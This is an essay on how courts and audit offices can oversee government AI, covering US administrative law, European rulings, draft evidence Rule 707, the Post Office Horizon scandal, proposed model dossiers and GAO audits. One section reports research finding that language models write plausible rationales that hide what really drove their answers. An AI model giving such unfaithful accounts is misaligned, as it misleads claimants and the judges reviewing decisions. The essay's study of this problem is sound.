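A judge who has all the information an outsider could hope to get about an AI system, including the agency's instructions to the model, the logs and the test results, still has to decide whether the agency acted lawfully. Statutes and precedents establish what the agency had to explain and when. They are much less useful for checking whether the explanation is true, and an agency can meet every legal requirement with an incorrect account of its software.

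### The reasons an agency must give

Judges can often find a fault in an agency's reasoning without being experts in the subject. In 1981 the US road safety agency scrapped a rule that would have required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. It said that most manufacturers would choose belts that drivers could easily detach, so the rule would save few lives. The Supreme Court rejected that decision in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) because the agency had never explained why it didn't just require airbags. A model's score contains no argument for a judge to check for such gaps, so an agency that relies on the score has to supply the argument itself.

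The agency must also have had its reasons when it acted. This rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). Managers of a utility company had bought its shares while it was reorganising, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them profit, saying that court precedents on trustees forbade the profit. The Supreme Court found that the precedents did not go that far and would not uphold the refusal on any other ground. The Commission then reached the same result for its own reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947. The Court applied the rule again in 2020, in a case about the government's attempt to end protection from deportation for people who had come to the country as children. It refused to consider new reasons that a later head of the Department of Homeland Security had written nine months after the decision.

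Courts are more lenient about facts. A judge must accept the findings in a Social Security disability case if "substantial evidence" supports them, a standard that requires less evidence than its name suggests. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), the agency had refused benefits to a former construction worker after an expert testified that there were about 360,000 jobs he could still do. She relied partly on her own private surveys and would not hand them over. The Supreme Court held that her refusal did not automatically disqualify her evidence. A judge might similarly accept the output of a model whose supplier won't release its test data, although the worker's lawyer could cross-examine the expert.

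### What *Loper Bright* changed

For 40 years, judges had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that rule in 2024 in *Loper Bright*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may give weight to an agency's view if they find it persuasive. Where Congress has left a choice to the agency, judges check only that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set.

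Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, whereas an agency could once defend its reading as reasonable. This helps people who challenge AI, because software that applies a statute always embodies some reading of it. Suppose the law gives a benefit to people who are "unable to work", and a model trained on old decisions refuses anyone who could manage ten hours a week. A judge can decide whether that reading is correct without knowing anything about the model. But she first has to notice that the model is applying a ten-hour test, which nobody wrote down and a single refusal won't reveal. To show the pattern, the plaintiff would need the results of many claims, but her file contains only her own.

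*Loper Bright* left deference on technical questions largely intact. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how they study a project's environmental effects. An agency defending a disputed model will therefore probably call its output a factual prediction rather than a reading of the statute. In the ten-hour example, both descriptions are plausible, and the judge's choice between them could decide the case.

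### When a language model writes the reasons

If an official refuses a claim because a payslip is missing and asks a chatbot to put that into a letter, the reason is still hers. Courts don't ask who typed a letter, and officials have always signed letters that junior staff drafted.

Whose reason the letter gives is much less clear when a scoring model recommends refusal, the official accepts the score, and only then a language model writes the letter, citing the missing payslip. The *Chenery* rule may not bar this reason, because the letter gives it before anyone sues. Yet the payslip may have played no part in the decision. The scoring model might have recommended refusal because of the claimant's address, and the language model, told to justify a refusal, might have picked the most respectable ground in the file.

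Language models can give plausible explanations that leave out what influenced their answers. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave two early chatbots sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Caputo calls such explanations "hallucinated rationales" and warns that agencies and courts may believe them. He adds that people do something similar, citing 1970s psychology research in which subjects misreported what had influenced their judgments.

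A judge would normally accept the reason given in the letter, since she can seldom question officials without strong evidence of bad faith. That restraint makes sense if an official actually had a reason for the decision. When a model wrote the reason after the choice, a better test would be whether someone with the power to decide considered that reason beforehand, and whether it affected the result. The agency's signature alone doesn't establish either point. In the humanities grants case, the letters carried the name of an acting chairman who later agreed that some of ChatGPT's explanations made no sense.

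An expert could test the stated reason by adding the missing payslip to the file and running the claim again. If the model still refuses it, the letter gave the wrong reason. Caputo proposes a similar test, which checks each stated factor against the system's behaviour in similar cases and each citation against the actual record. But if an official considered both the score and the file before deciding, an expert can rerun the model but can't reproduce the official's reasoning.

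### Four European rulings

European courts have required governments to explain more about their software. In the Netherlands, a farmer who wants to keep more cattle may need a permit, because nitrogen from the manure can settle on protected nature reserves. Government software called AERIUS calculates how much. Environmental groups challenged several permits, and in May 2017 the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for most disputes with the government, warned that such software can become a "black box" for anyone who wants to contest its results. It held that ministers must publish the software's choices, data and assumptions in full, in good time and without being asked. The court struck down the government's nitrogen program in 2019 because it counted on improvements to nature that were not yet certain, but the duty to publish still applies.

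The Dutch government was less open about SyRI, a system that combined records on tax, benefits, housing and other subjects to pick out people who might be committing fraud. It would not disclose the risk model, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour if they knew how it worked. It told the District Court of The Hague that SyRI merely compared existing data and did not learn from it. In February 2020 the judges said they could not check this because they had not seen the model. They held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, in large part because nobody outside the government could verify how the system worked. The state did not appeal.

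In *Bridges* (2020), the police themselves did not know whether their software was biased. South Wales Police used live facial recognition to compare passers-by in Cardiff with a watchlist, and scanned the face of Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner. The English Court of Appeal ruled the use unlawful, partly because individual officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on the list and where to place the cameras. It also held that the force had breached its legal duty to consider equality. The force had never tried to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities, and the manufacturer kept the training data confidential. The judges found no proof of bias, but they held that a public body can't hand the equality duty to a supplier and that having officers check each match did not fulfil it.

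The ruling led to tests of the software by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, on behalf of two police forces. The laboratory reported in 2023 that the software wrongly matched Black people more often than others at looser settings, but it found no statistically significant difference at stricter ones.

The EU's Court of Justice has said the most about what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her a poor risk. The information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit was good. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the court held that EU privacy law entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a mathematical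 formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand them. The agency might satisfy the law by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If it claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation.

The defendant was private, but the same privacy law binds public authorities when they automate a decision or rely heavily on an automated score. The AI Act's right to an explanation is broader, covering the role that most kinds of high-risk system played in a decision, even if an official made the final choice.

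A claimant can use an explanation such as "Your claim would have succeeded if your income had been €200 lower", and an expert can check it with the same experiment as adding the payslip and running the claim again. But the explanation doesn't show whether the income limit is lawful, and for a model with hundreds of inputs there may be many such explanations, from which the agency can choose the least embarrassing.

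### Technical help for the judge

Few judges have staff who could run such an experiment. Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a US federal judge may appoint an independent expert. Both sides can question the expert, and in civil cases they usually pay the expert's fees. The judge may instead appoint a technical adviser, who explains the subject in private, much as a law clerk would. An adviser is quicker, but the parties don't hear the advice, so they can't correct mistakes in it. Judges seldom appoint experts. In a survey published in 1993 by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research body, only about a fifth of the trial judges who replied had ever appointed one, and about half of those had done so only once.

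The record rule is another obstacle. In an ordinary challenge to an agency, the judge may hear outside evidence that helps her follow technical material, but she isn't supposed to hold a new trial on whether the agency was right. She could therefore hear an expert explain what an error rate means, but perhaps not one who spent a month testing the model and reports that it fails. Dutch administrative judges have an easier time, at least on environmental matters, because they can turn to StAB, a standing foundation of independent experts.

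If the agency has kept the large language model it used, an expert can measure how often the model gets similar claims wrong and test whether changing a fact changes the outcome, even without fully explaining why it gave a particular answer. That is probably enough for most cases. Judges already accept evidence from drug tests and DNA analysis based on known error rates, without understanding the chemistry.

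### Evidence produced by machines

American judges have been trying to write a rule for AI evidence at trial. If an expert witness relies on an AI tool, Rule 702 already requires the judge to check that the method is reliable. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin sees a gap when the witness is not an expert. According to his abstract, which Solum (2026) reproduces in *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

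The judiciary's advisory committee on evidence drafted Rule 707 to fill the gap by applying the Rule 702 test to the output itself. In May 2025 it voted eight to one to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The comment period ran until February 2026. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) records that some respondents saw no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that prosecutors were already offering machine-generated evidence without experts. Most thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

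Judge Jesse Furman's committee rewrote the draft in response. The new text covers only "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the accompanying note, judges should ask whether the training data represent the people involved, whether anyone independent has evaluated the system, and whether its records let someone reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the judge should usually exclude the evidence, unless an expert can show how the system's makers trained it and that it rarely errs.

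The rule is not in force and may never be. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided to put the new draft before technical experts in the autumn instead of republishing it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version would need more than three years to take effect. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether any rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from a coalition of companies and defence lawyers. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

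Even if the judiciary adopted Rule 707, it would do little for most people challenging an agency. It would govern what a party may present at trial, but judges review most agency decisions on the record, without a trial. Agencies' own hearings don't follow the federal rules of evidence, so a benefits judge inside an agency could consider a score that a criminal court would exclude. The rule would matter most in prosecutions, including those that rely on facial recognition.

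### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts start from the opposite position to the draft American rule. Until 2000, a party offering a document from a computer had to prove that the machine was operating properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and according to a UK government press release, courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is explicit evidence to the contrary.

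The state-owned Post Office shows what can follow. From 1999 it required the people who ran its branches to use Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often prosecuted them itself. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports over 900 wrongful prosecutions, and many defendants went to prison. In 2019 a High Court judge found that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The courts then began to overturn convictions, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute.

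A defendant could rebut the presumption, but she needed evidence of a fault, and Fujitsu kept the list of known errors. A branch manager could say only that the figures were wrong and that she hadn't taken the money, and a guilty manager would have said the same. Anyone contesting a government model is in much the same position, because the agency and its supplier hold the error rates.

The old law would not have prevented this. Before the repeal, courts accepted weak proof that a computer worked. In a 1993 shoplifting case, a store detective's evidence that the tills had given no trouble was enough. The Post Office could easily have found a witness to say the same about Horizon. Probable Futures' evidence to the government calls both the old requirement and the presumption outdated, because the justice system increasingly relies on models that deal in probabilities. A facial recognition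 program can work as designed and still pick the wrong person one time in 50. The court therefore needs to know how often the program is wrong in conditions like those of the case, rather than whether it was working properly.

In January 2025, the government used the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) to ask for views on changing the law. The presumption still applied in March 2026, when a member of the House of Lords called it an "absurdity" and pressed for changes to the rules of court procedure, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

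### Caputo's three proposals

Caputo thinks AI could make complex government easier to oversee. He wants judges to ask whether an agency tested its AI system properly, rather than ask for a convincing account of each AI-assisted decision. He thinks such an account would only show that the agency "can tell a good story" about its system. He proposes three changes to US law to make this kind of review possible.

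The agency would first have to keep a Model and System Dossier for every AI system it relies on in making rules or deciding cases. The dossier would state what the system does and how much say people have in its decisions, including whether reviewers ever overrule it. It would cover the data, the measured error rates for different groups of people, the results of attempts to make the system fail, and the plan for detecting declines in performance. It would also record what explanations the system can produce and how far to trust them, every change to the system, and the officials responsible. If a supplier's secrecy left gaps in the dossier, the agency would have to say what was missing and why. Systems with more serious effects would need more detail.

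The dossier would be part of the administrative record, so the agency would have to preserve it and a plaintiff could challenge its weaknesses. That would be a large improvement on the record the government filed in the humanities grants case. But a dossier requires someone to disclose that a system was used, and an official who privately asks a chatbot about a claim will not open one.

Under Caputo's second change, an agency could not replace a model without notice if the new one behaves very differently. He would look at whether the update shifts the rate or pattern of approvals, which factors drive the results, and how particular groups fare, and whether the underlying design is new. If the differences are material, the agency would have to update the dossier, announce the change and explain its expected effects. Minor updates would need only a log entry.

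Caputo is less clear about how much procedure a material change requires. He describes the duty as lighter than notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposal and answers the public's objections. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that judges may not impose more procedure than the APA does, so he argues that a material change in effect amends the agency's rule and should go through the existing process for amending rules. For many rules, that process is notice and comment. An agency that updates a model every few months could meet the lighter duty but hardly the heavier one, so Congress would probably have to choose between them.

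Finally, judges would defer to audits. If the agency had kept the dossier, tested and monitored the system, and had an independent party confirm that it met the standards, the judge would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. A plaintiff could still win by finding a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed. An agency that had done none of this would face a more sceptical judge. In Caputo's account, an agency's expertise alone does not earn it this deference.

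### Where the proposals fit

Caputo sorts agency decisions into three types, and his proposals suit some better than others. All three changes work best for high-volume decisions under fairly definite criteria, such as benefit claims, licences and permits, because errors can be counted across thousands of comparable cases and one audit can cover them all. However, the audit mostly protects claimants as a group. A system that wrongly refuses 3% of 100,000 claims may pass a sensible audit, and the presumption of reasonableness would then work against each of the 3,000 people wrongly refused. They would need the dossier and also an explanation of their own results, of the kind the EU court described.

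Technical rules, such as limits on air pollution, combine science, economics and policy. There may be no past answers to score a model against. An audit could show that software summarised the public comments accurately, or that a dispersion model predicted measured pollution well, but it can't resolve the remaining scientific uncertainty. Caputo hopes only to make expert judgment easier to examine, and the dossier is useful for that. Deference is riskier, because a judge might take a good audit of the tools as proof that the rule itself was sound.

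Some decisions depend on values, such as how to weigh privacy against security. Caputo would not let AI make these decisions, but would use it to set out the options and show who gains and loses from each. He fears "values laundering", in which an agency hides a political choice behind a calculation. An audit cannot certify such a choice, but a dossier can expose it by requiring the agency to explain, for instance, who chose the error rate and why.

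The types overlap. Detecting benefit fraud looks like a high-volume factual task, but someone also has to decide how many innocent families the agency may investigate to catch one fraudster. In a system like SyRI, that is the most important decision in the program, and a judge who deferred to the audit as a technical matter would miss it.

### An agency that changes its model in July

To see how the proposals would work together, suppose an agency uses an AI model to decide 100,000 disability claims in each half of the year and switches to a newer model on 1 July. The old model approved 40% of claims.

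Under current US law, a claimant whose application was refused in August might never learn that the agency had switched models. Her refusal letter would give a reason, and the record would contain her medical file. If the agency treated the new model as a computer upgrade, it would not announce the change.

Under Caputo's proposals the agency would run both models on the same past claims before switching. Suppose that, of 10,000 claims, the old model approves 4,000 and the new one 3,700. The approval rate falls by three percentage points, but the outcome changes for 900 claimants, or 9%, because the new model refuses 600 people whom the old one approved and approves 300 whom the old one refused. If the test claims are typical, about 6,000 people in the second half of the year will be refused a benefit that they would have received in June.

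If the agency treated only a five-point change in the approval rate as material, it would miss this switch, as well as one that turned 4,500 approvals into denials and 4,500 denials into approvals. Looking at the factors behind decisions, as Caputo does, would catch some of these cases, but counting changed decisions is simpler. The test needs enough claims too. With only 200, the same switch would produce about six fewer approvals, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of four. The agency should also run the old model twice, since a language model may decide the same claim differently on a second attempt.

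Some of the 6,000 may have been getting the benefit by mistake, so a lower approval rate doesn't show that the new model is worse. An independent panel of doctors and claims officials could review the 900 disputed cases and say which model was right more often. Claimants' lawyers would then learn from the notice that something had changed, and the dossier would contain the panel's findings.

If the August claimant sued, the log would show which model had handled her claim. The judge would not defer to the agency on the new model if it had audited only the old one. If it had audited the new model too, she would presume that the model's handling of the medical evidence was reasonable. But she would not defer if the new model refused people because it applied a narrower definition of "disabled", since after *Loper Bright* she decides what that word means. If she ruled against the agency, she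 could order it to reopen refusals made since 1 July. Caputo warns that cancelling every decision a system has made could overwhelm an agency and leave people without an answer, though he accepts that it may be necessary if the system systematically refused people who qualified.

The weak point is that the agency decides whether its own change is material. If it decides the change isn't, it publishes nothing, and nobody has a reason to ask for the log. A supplier might also update a model it hosts without telling the agency. A short public notice of every version change, material or not, would take little effort and give outsiders a reason to ask for the log.

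### Whether audits become paperwork

Caputo blames accumulated paperwork for slowing government down, yet the dossier adds more paperwork. He raises this objection himself and grants that it "has force against a regime that relies on procedure alone".

He has three replies. First, if agencies and courts adopt AI, they will do so through their existing procedures, so any workable reform has to start there. Second, he argues that the work of oversight is different this time. Checking an answer usually takes less work than producing it, and an agency can reuse an audit across many cases, so the work of oversight could grow more slowly than the complexity of what government does. Third, better methods for examining a model's internal reasoning, and AI systems that check the work of others, might eventually let judges rely less on procedure. He calls these methods uncertain, and none of the three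 proposals depends on them.

The cost argument is the most important of the three. Caputo says that if auditing costs rise in step with the complexity of the models, the dossier becomes one more layer and his proposal fails. Nobody knows yet whether they will, because no US court defers to agencies on these terms. The July example gives him some support, because the agency could reuse its 10,000 test claims for the next model. But the panel of doctors would have to meet again each time the models disagreed, which would account for most of the cost.

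Audits that are easy to run can still be uninformative, because an agency that wants deference has an incentive to choose a test it will easily pass. Agencies also leave much of the existing paperwork undone. Brookings found risk details missing for most high-impact uses in operation. Caputo answers that outsiders can compare an audit with what later happened, which they can't do with an official's private reasoning. That works if the audit reports numbers. The laboratory that tested facial recognition after *Bridges* published error rates for different groups at different settings, and a defendant's expert could repeat the experiment. Idaho's staff, by contrast, never measured how many people their budget formula gave too little. Caputo's rules would have required them to measure the error or leave that part of the dossier blank, and a judge could notice the omission without knowing any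 statistics.

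## What audit offices can examine, and what they have found

An auditor could have measured the error in Idaho's formula in any year, without waiting for someone who had lost money to sue. Auditors can also examine every score a program produced last year, rather than a single decision, along with the contract for the program and the training of the staff who used it. They can review a system while an agency is still testing it, before it has harmed anyone.

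Audit offices have much less power once they finish an audit. A court can cancel a decision, but an audit office can only publish its findings and recommend changes, which the agency may reject. A claimant who learns from an audit that a program probably misjudged her still has to appeal. Audit offices also usually cannot question policy. By law, the UK's National Audit Office (NAO) may not question the merits of the government's policy objectives. It could report that a fraud model accuses the wrong people, but it could not say that the government should make fraud a lower priority.

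GAO also has little freedom to choose its subjects. Work that Congress requires by statute or that its members request takes up at least 95% of GAO's resources, according to *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026). If nobody in Congress asks about a system, GAO will probably not examine it. A senator can ask without having suffered any harm, though, so this requirement is much easier to meet than a court's.

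### How auditors examine an AI system

In 2021 GAO published an accountability framework for AI, which groups its advice under governance, data, performance and monitoring. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK wrote a guide to auditing machine learning because public auditors had little guidance, according to INTOSAI Journal's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*. Brazil's audit office has since joined them. Their current catalogue, described in NAO's *AI auditing tool*, covers topics from governance to changes an agency makes after launch. The American and European approaches overlap enough that one example, a model that selects benefit claims for fraud checks, can illustrate both.

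Auditors begin with the model's purpose and the law that allows it. They establish who is responsible for the model and what that person knew when approving it. Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, went further in an audit it carried out in 2023 and 2024. Using the criteria in its *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, its auditors checked whether agencies had put their rules on ownership into practice and whether they reassessed the risks at fixed intervals. Responsibility matters because, according to NAO's *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, the people who build a model are seldom the people who use it to make decisions. The builders often concentrate on raising a single number, such as accuracy, and may not know about a legal requirement that conflicts with it.

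Auditors can also examine the data. If investigators mostly checked claimants in a few districts, their records will contain more fraud from those districts, and a model trained on the records will send investigators back there. Auditors therefore need to know how the agency collected its data and what it threw away. In Idaho, they would have noticed that officials had discarded most of the records.

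To measure a model's performance, auditors can draw a random sample of claims, have experienced officials decide them from scratch, and compare their decisions with the model's. If the model got 20 out of 400 wrong, its error rate in the sample is 5%, and the rate across all claims is probably between 3% and 7%, which is precise enough to decide whether the agency has a problem.

The same sample is much less useful for detecting bias. If 40 of the 400 claimants belong to a minority and the model misjudged two of them, the group's error rate in the sample is again 5%, but its true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 17%. The auditors would have to draw many more claims from the group. They would also need to know who belongs to it, and agencies often don't record that.

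Auditing a model's security is closer to traditional auditing, because the model is usually part of a larger computer system. Auditors check who can change the model or its instructions, whether the supplier can replace the model without telling anyone, whether former staff still have working accounts, and whether the logs would reveal tampering.

Finally, auditors examine what officials do with the model's recommendations. If officials accepted 9,990 of 10,000, either the model is very good or nobody is checking it. Auditors could find out which by adding some wrong recommendations to a test batch and counting how many the officials catch.

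This procedure works well for a model that scores thousands of claims, but it works badly when an official consults a general chatbot at his own discretion, because auditors have no list of those decisions to sample from.

### Audits in the Netherlands, Britain and Australia

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which is an audit office despite its name, reported in *Understanding algorithms* (2021) that its auditors had been able to analyse the algorithms they examined, which were not black boxes. A year earlier, the judges in the SyRI case could not do the same because the government had withheld the model. The difference was due more to access than to technology, but this does not show that the auditors could have analysed a large language model as easily.

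The Court of Audit then tested nine algorithms in detail. The government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the auditors wrote one in 2021 with help from government organisations. It covered privacy, computer security, the model and its data, and responsibility for the system. The auditors used a risk analysis to choose the nine, drawing from as many organisations as possible, according to the court's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Some were simple, such as the one that finds the right address for a traffic fine. Others made part of the decision, for instance on housing benefit.

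Six of the nine algorithms failed the basic requirements. Weaknesses included poor control over how well the algorithm worked, unchecked bias and inadequate protection against unauthorised access. The auditors had looked for risky systems, so the result doesn't mean that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail. It is still a poor score for systems already in use, in a country that had just been through the childcare benefits scandal.

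The auditors also considered the drawbacks of switching an algorithm off. The Social Insurance Bank, which runs several Dutch benefits, had stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) notes that staff then had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. A court that cancels a system would seldom hear about such drawbacks unless the government raised them.

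The Court of Audit surveyed 70 organisations in 2024 and found that they had not assessed the risks of more than half of their AI systems. The same survey found that most of the systems were missing from the public register.

In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to pick out possibly fraudulent requests for advance payments of universal credit, the main benefit for people of working age. The National Audit Office reported in 2023 that the department had only a limited ability to test whether this was unfair to particular groups, partly because many claimants hadn't answered optional questions about their background. The auditors therefore couldn't say whether the model was biased. An internal assessment from 2024, which campaigners obtained under freedom of information law, found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and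 nationality. The department defended the system by saying that an official always makes the final decision.

In February 2025, the Australian National Audit Office reported on the use of AI at the country's tax office. The tax office had 43 AI models in operation and had not completed its own data ethics assessments for 74% of them. The auditors judged the tax office's arrangements for adopting AI "partly effective" and made seven recommendations.

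In all three countries, most of the auditors' findings were about checks that nobody had done. These findings don't prove that the models treated people badly, but the agencies could not show otherwise, and a claimant's lawyer could use the audit to ask why.

### The Pentagon's AI office

The US Defense Department publishes no AI inventory, so audits are one of the few ways for outsiders to learn about its AI systems. In October 2026 GAO reported on the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, which the department calls Responsible AI. Officials told GAO that the department had 378 AI uses as of February 2026. The uses GAO examined included target-recognition software and agents that carry out tasks.

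The department had divided the work into 64 tasks and left most of them to the armed services and other parts of the organisation. A central office under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer provides guidance and oversees the effort. By February 2026, the office had filled only three of the ten posts authorised for overseeing responsible use, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. That is three people for 378 uses, although the services also have their own staff working on responsible use.

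The office had also moved down the hierarchy. Since August 2025 its head has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary, the department's second-in-command. In January 2026 the secretary called for an "AI first" force. His strategy redefined Responsible AI to include using models whose suppliers place no limits on lawful military uses.

GAO recommended that the office decide who does what in the forum where officials discuss Responsible AI problems, decide how often the forum meets, and address its own staff shortage. These modest recommendations concern the management of AI, so they don't show whether any of the 378 uses makes dangerous mistakes. But a department without enough staff to check its own AI will have little test evidence to give an outside auditor.

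### When agencies withhold records

American auditors have recently had trouble getting even basic records from civilian agencies. DOGE staff worked inside many agencies and could use their computer systems. Democratic members of Congress asked GAO to find out what the DOGE teams at six agencies had access to and whether they followed security rules. The audit ran from March 2025 to September 2026. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) concluded that the teams at four agencies had access to more than 23 systems, which held personal information and handled contracts, grants and finances. GAO could not establish what the teams could do in those systems, including whether they could view personal information or change data. The VA and the Small Business Administration did not answer any of its questions about access.

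The other agencies provided partial records. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, showed that six members of its DOGE team had received a privacy briefing and four had finished security training, but offered no proof for the rest. The Education Department provided signed security rules for five of its six team members. GAO asked repeatedly for the sixth member's signed copy and got no reply.

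The auditors asked much simpler questions than an audit of AI would require. Agencies have long kept track of who has an account on which system. An agency that won't tell an auditor who could change its data is unlikely to volunteer a model's instructions and a log of its outputs. Part of DOGE was due to close on 4 July 2026, nearly three months before the report came out.

Three agencies cited lawsuits or the sensitivity of the information as reasons for withholding records. GAO replied that it had routinely received and protected the same kind of records. Two agencies disputed GAO's authority, according to *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). One was the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, whose general counsel argued that GAO has no power to carry out an audit at the request of a committee's ranking member, the most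 senior member from the minority party (letter quoted in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*, Bracken, 2026).

The statute's wording gives this argument some support. GAO must evaluate a programme when a responsible committee asks, and a ranking member is not a committee. But the statute also lets the head of GAO start an evaluation on their own initiative, so it should not matter who suggested the subject. If agencies could ignore audits suggested by ranking members, then whenever one party held both the White House and Congress, the other could rely on GAO only for reviews that a statute required. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, so this argument will soon matter less.

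It is hard to tell how common the refusals are because GAO doesn't count the audits that run into trouble. Edda Emmanuelli Perez, GAO's general counsel, told staff in May 2026 that there had been "some outright denials", according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog*. She told NOTUS that GAO gets what it needs for most of its work. For another report on DOGE, GAO asked 25 agencies for personnel records. Nine supplied them, six said they had nobody who met the criteria, and ten sent nothing or sent the records too late, MeriTalk reported.

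Agencies also resisted auditors before 2025. GAO complained in 2024 that the Biden administration's Education Department regularly delayed information, and GAO needed members of Congress to intervene. When it studied a senator's hold on military promotions, none of the 12 generals, admirals and civilian leaders it approached would talk. But GAO says agencies now refuse records they used to hand over without difficulty.

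Two of the DOGE audits show how much more auditors can establish when they get the records, whether the findings are good or bad for DOGE. At the Treasury bureau that makes most federal payments, GAO picked 14 security controls that should have applied to the DOGE team. The bureau had fully implemented five, according to MeriTalk's *DOGE access to Treasury payment systems created IT security risks*. Because its software wasn't set up to block unencrypted payment data, a DOGE employee could send some outside the bureau. At the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, GAO checked the sign-in logs and found no evidence that DOGE staff had entered the systems during the period it reviewed.

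GAO can in principle take an agency to court for its records. It first sends a formal demand, then reports the refusal to the president and Congress, and after 20 days it can sue. The president or the director of OMB can block the suit by certifying that the record is of a protected kind, such as internal deliberation, and that disclosure would seriously impair the government's work. GAO sued in 2002 to get the records of an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney. A judge dismissed the case because the head of GAO had suffered no personal injury, and GAO did not appeal. In 2017 Congress confirmed GAO's right to sue for records, but Congress can't remove the constitutional requirement of an injury, so another judge might reach the same result.

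GAO can test commercial chatbots without an agency's cooperation. It published the results of one such test in November 2026, so it has staff who can do the work, and no department can stop it from examining a product that anyone can buy. GAO would learn less from such tests about the chatbot a benefits office uses, because its answers also depend on the office's instructions and the files connected to the model, which only the office can supply.

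### Staff and money

GAO is shrinking while agencies' use of AI grows. Brown told a Senate subcommittee that GAO had the equivalent of 3,556 full-time staff in 2025, has 3,353 in 2026, and plans for 3,210 in 2027 even if Congress grants the 5.9% funding increase it requested. Its budget has been flat since 2024, so it has covered pay rises and inflation by reducing staff.

In June 2025 a House subcommittee voted to cut GAO's budget by 48%, to $415 million. Gene Dodaro, who then headed GAO, warned that this would mean losing at least 2,200 people, or 63% of the workforce, MeriTalk reported. Democrats on the subcommittee blamed the proposed cut on White House anger at GAO's investigations into whether the administration could withhold money that Congress had approved. Congress did not adopt the cut.

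Almost 200 employees left after those funding fights. Brown said the Information Technology Group had been particularly hard hit, according to FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures*. This group appears to run GAO's own computers, so its losses don't directly reduce the number of people who audit AI. But they will slow GAO's efforts to modernise its systems, and Brown expects staff losses across the organisation to delay the start of some audits.

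Dodaro told Congress in 2025 that GAO had tripled its science and technology capacity since 2019, on instructions from Congress. He also warned that the proposed cut would drive away people with rare skills. An auditor who can test a model could earn far more at the company that made it, so GAO would struggle to replace those who left.

### Whether agencies act on the advice

By July 2025, agencies had carried out only 11% of GAO's December 2023 recommendations on AI. By contrast, Brown reports that by August 2025 they had carried out about 84% of the more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations made since 2010.

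The comparison exaggerates the difference, because agencies have had up to 15 years to act on the cybersecurity advice but had only 19 months to act on the AI advice. The White House also replaced the rules on AI in the meantime, which gave agencies a reason to wait. But 19 months is a long time for several of the AI recommendations, which involved little more than making a list complete and accurate.

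More recent recommendations have had no better results. GAO made six to the Treasury bureau in April 2026. The bureau agreed with three and took no position on the others, and by September it had implemented none. In an October 2026 report, GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI.

Congress can give an auditor's advice the force of law, and it often does. The spending bills for 2026 contained more than 30 instructions to agencies based on GAO's work, Brown said. Auditors also influence agencies in ways that implementation rates don't measure, such as when officials test a model because they expect an audit. Nobody has quantified that effect for AI, but it probably depends on whether officials expect the auditors to get the records.

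### Who runs the audit office

The comptroller general, who heads GAO, serves a single 15-year term. The president nominates a candidate after congressional leaders suggest names, and the Senate confirms. Only Congress can remove the comptroller general, by impeachment or by a joint resolution giving one of a few listed reasons. WMRA (2025) reported that DOGE tried to place a team at GAO in May 2025 and that GAO refused. GAO's leaders reminded staff that they worked for Congress and that executive orders did not apply to them.

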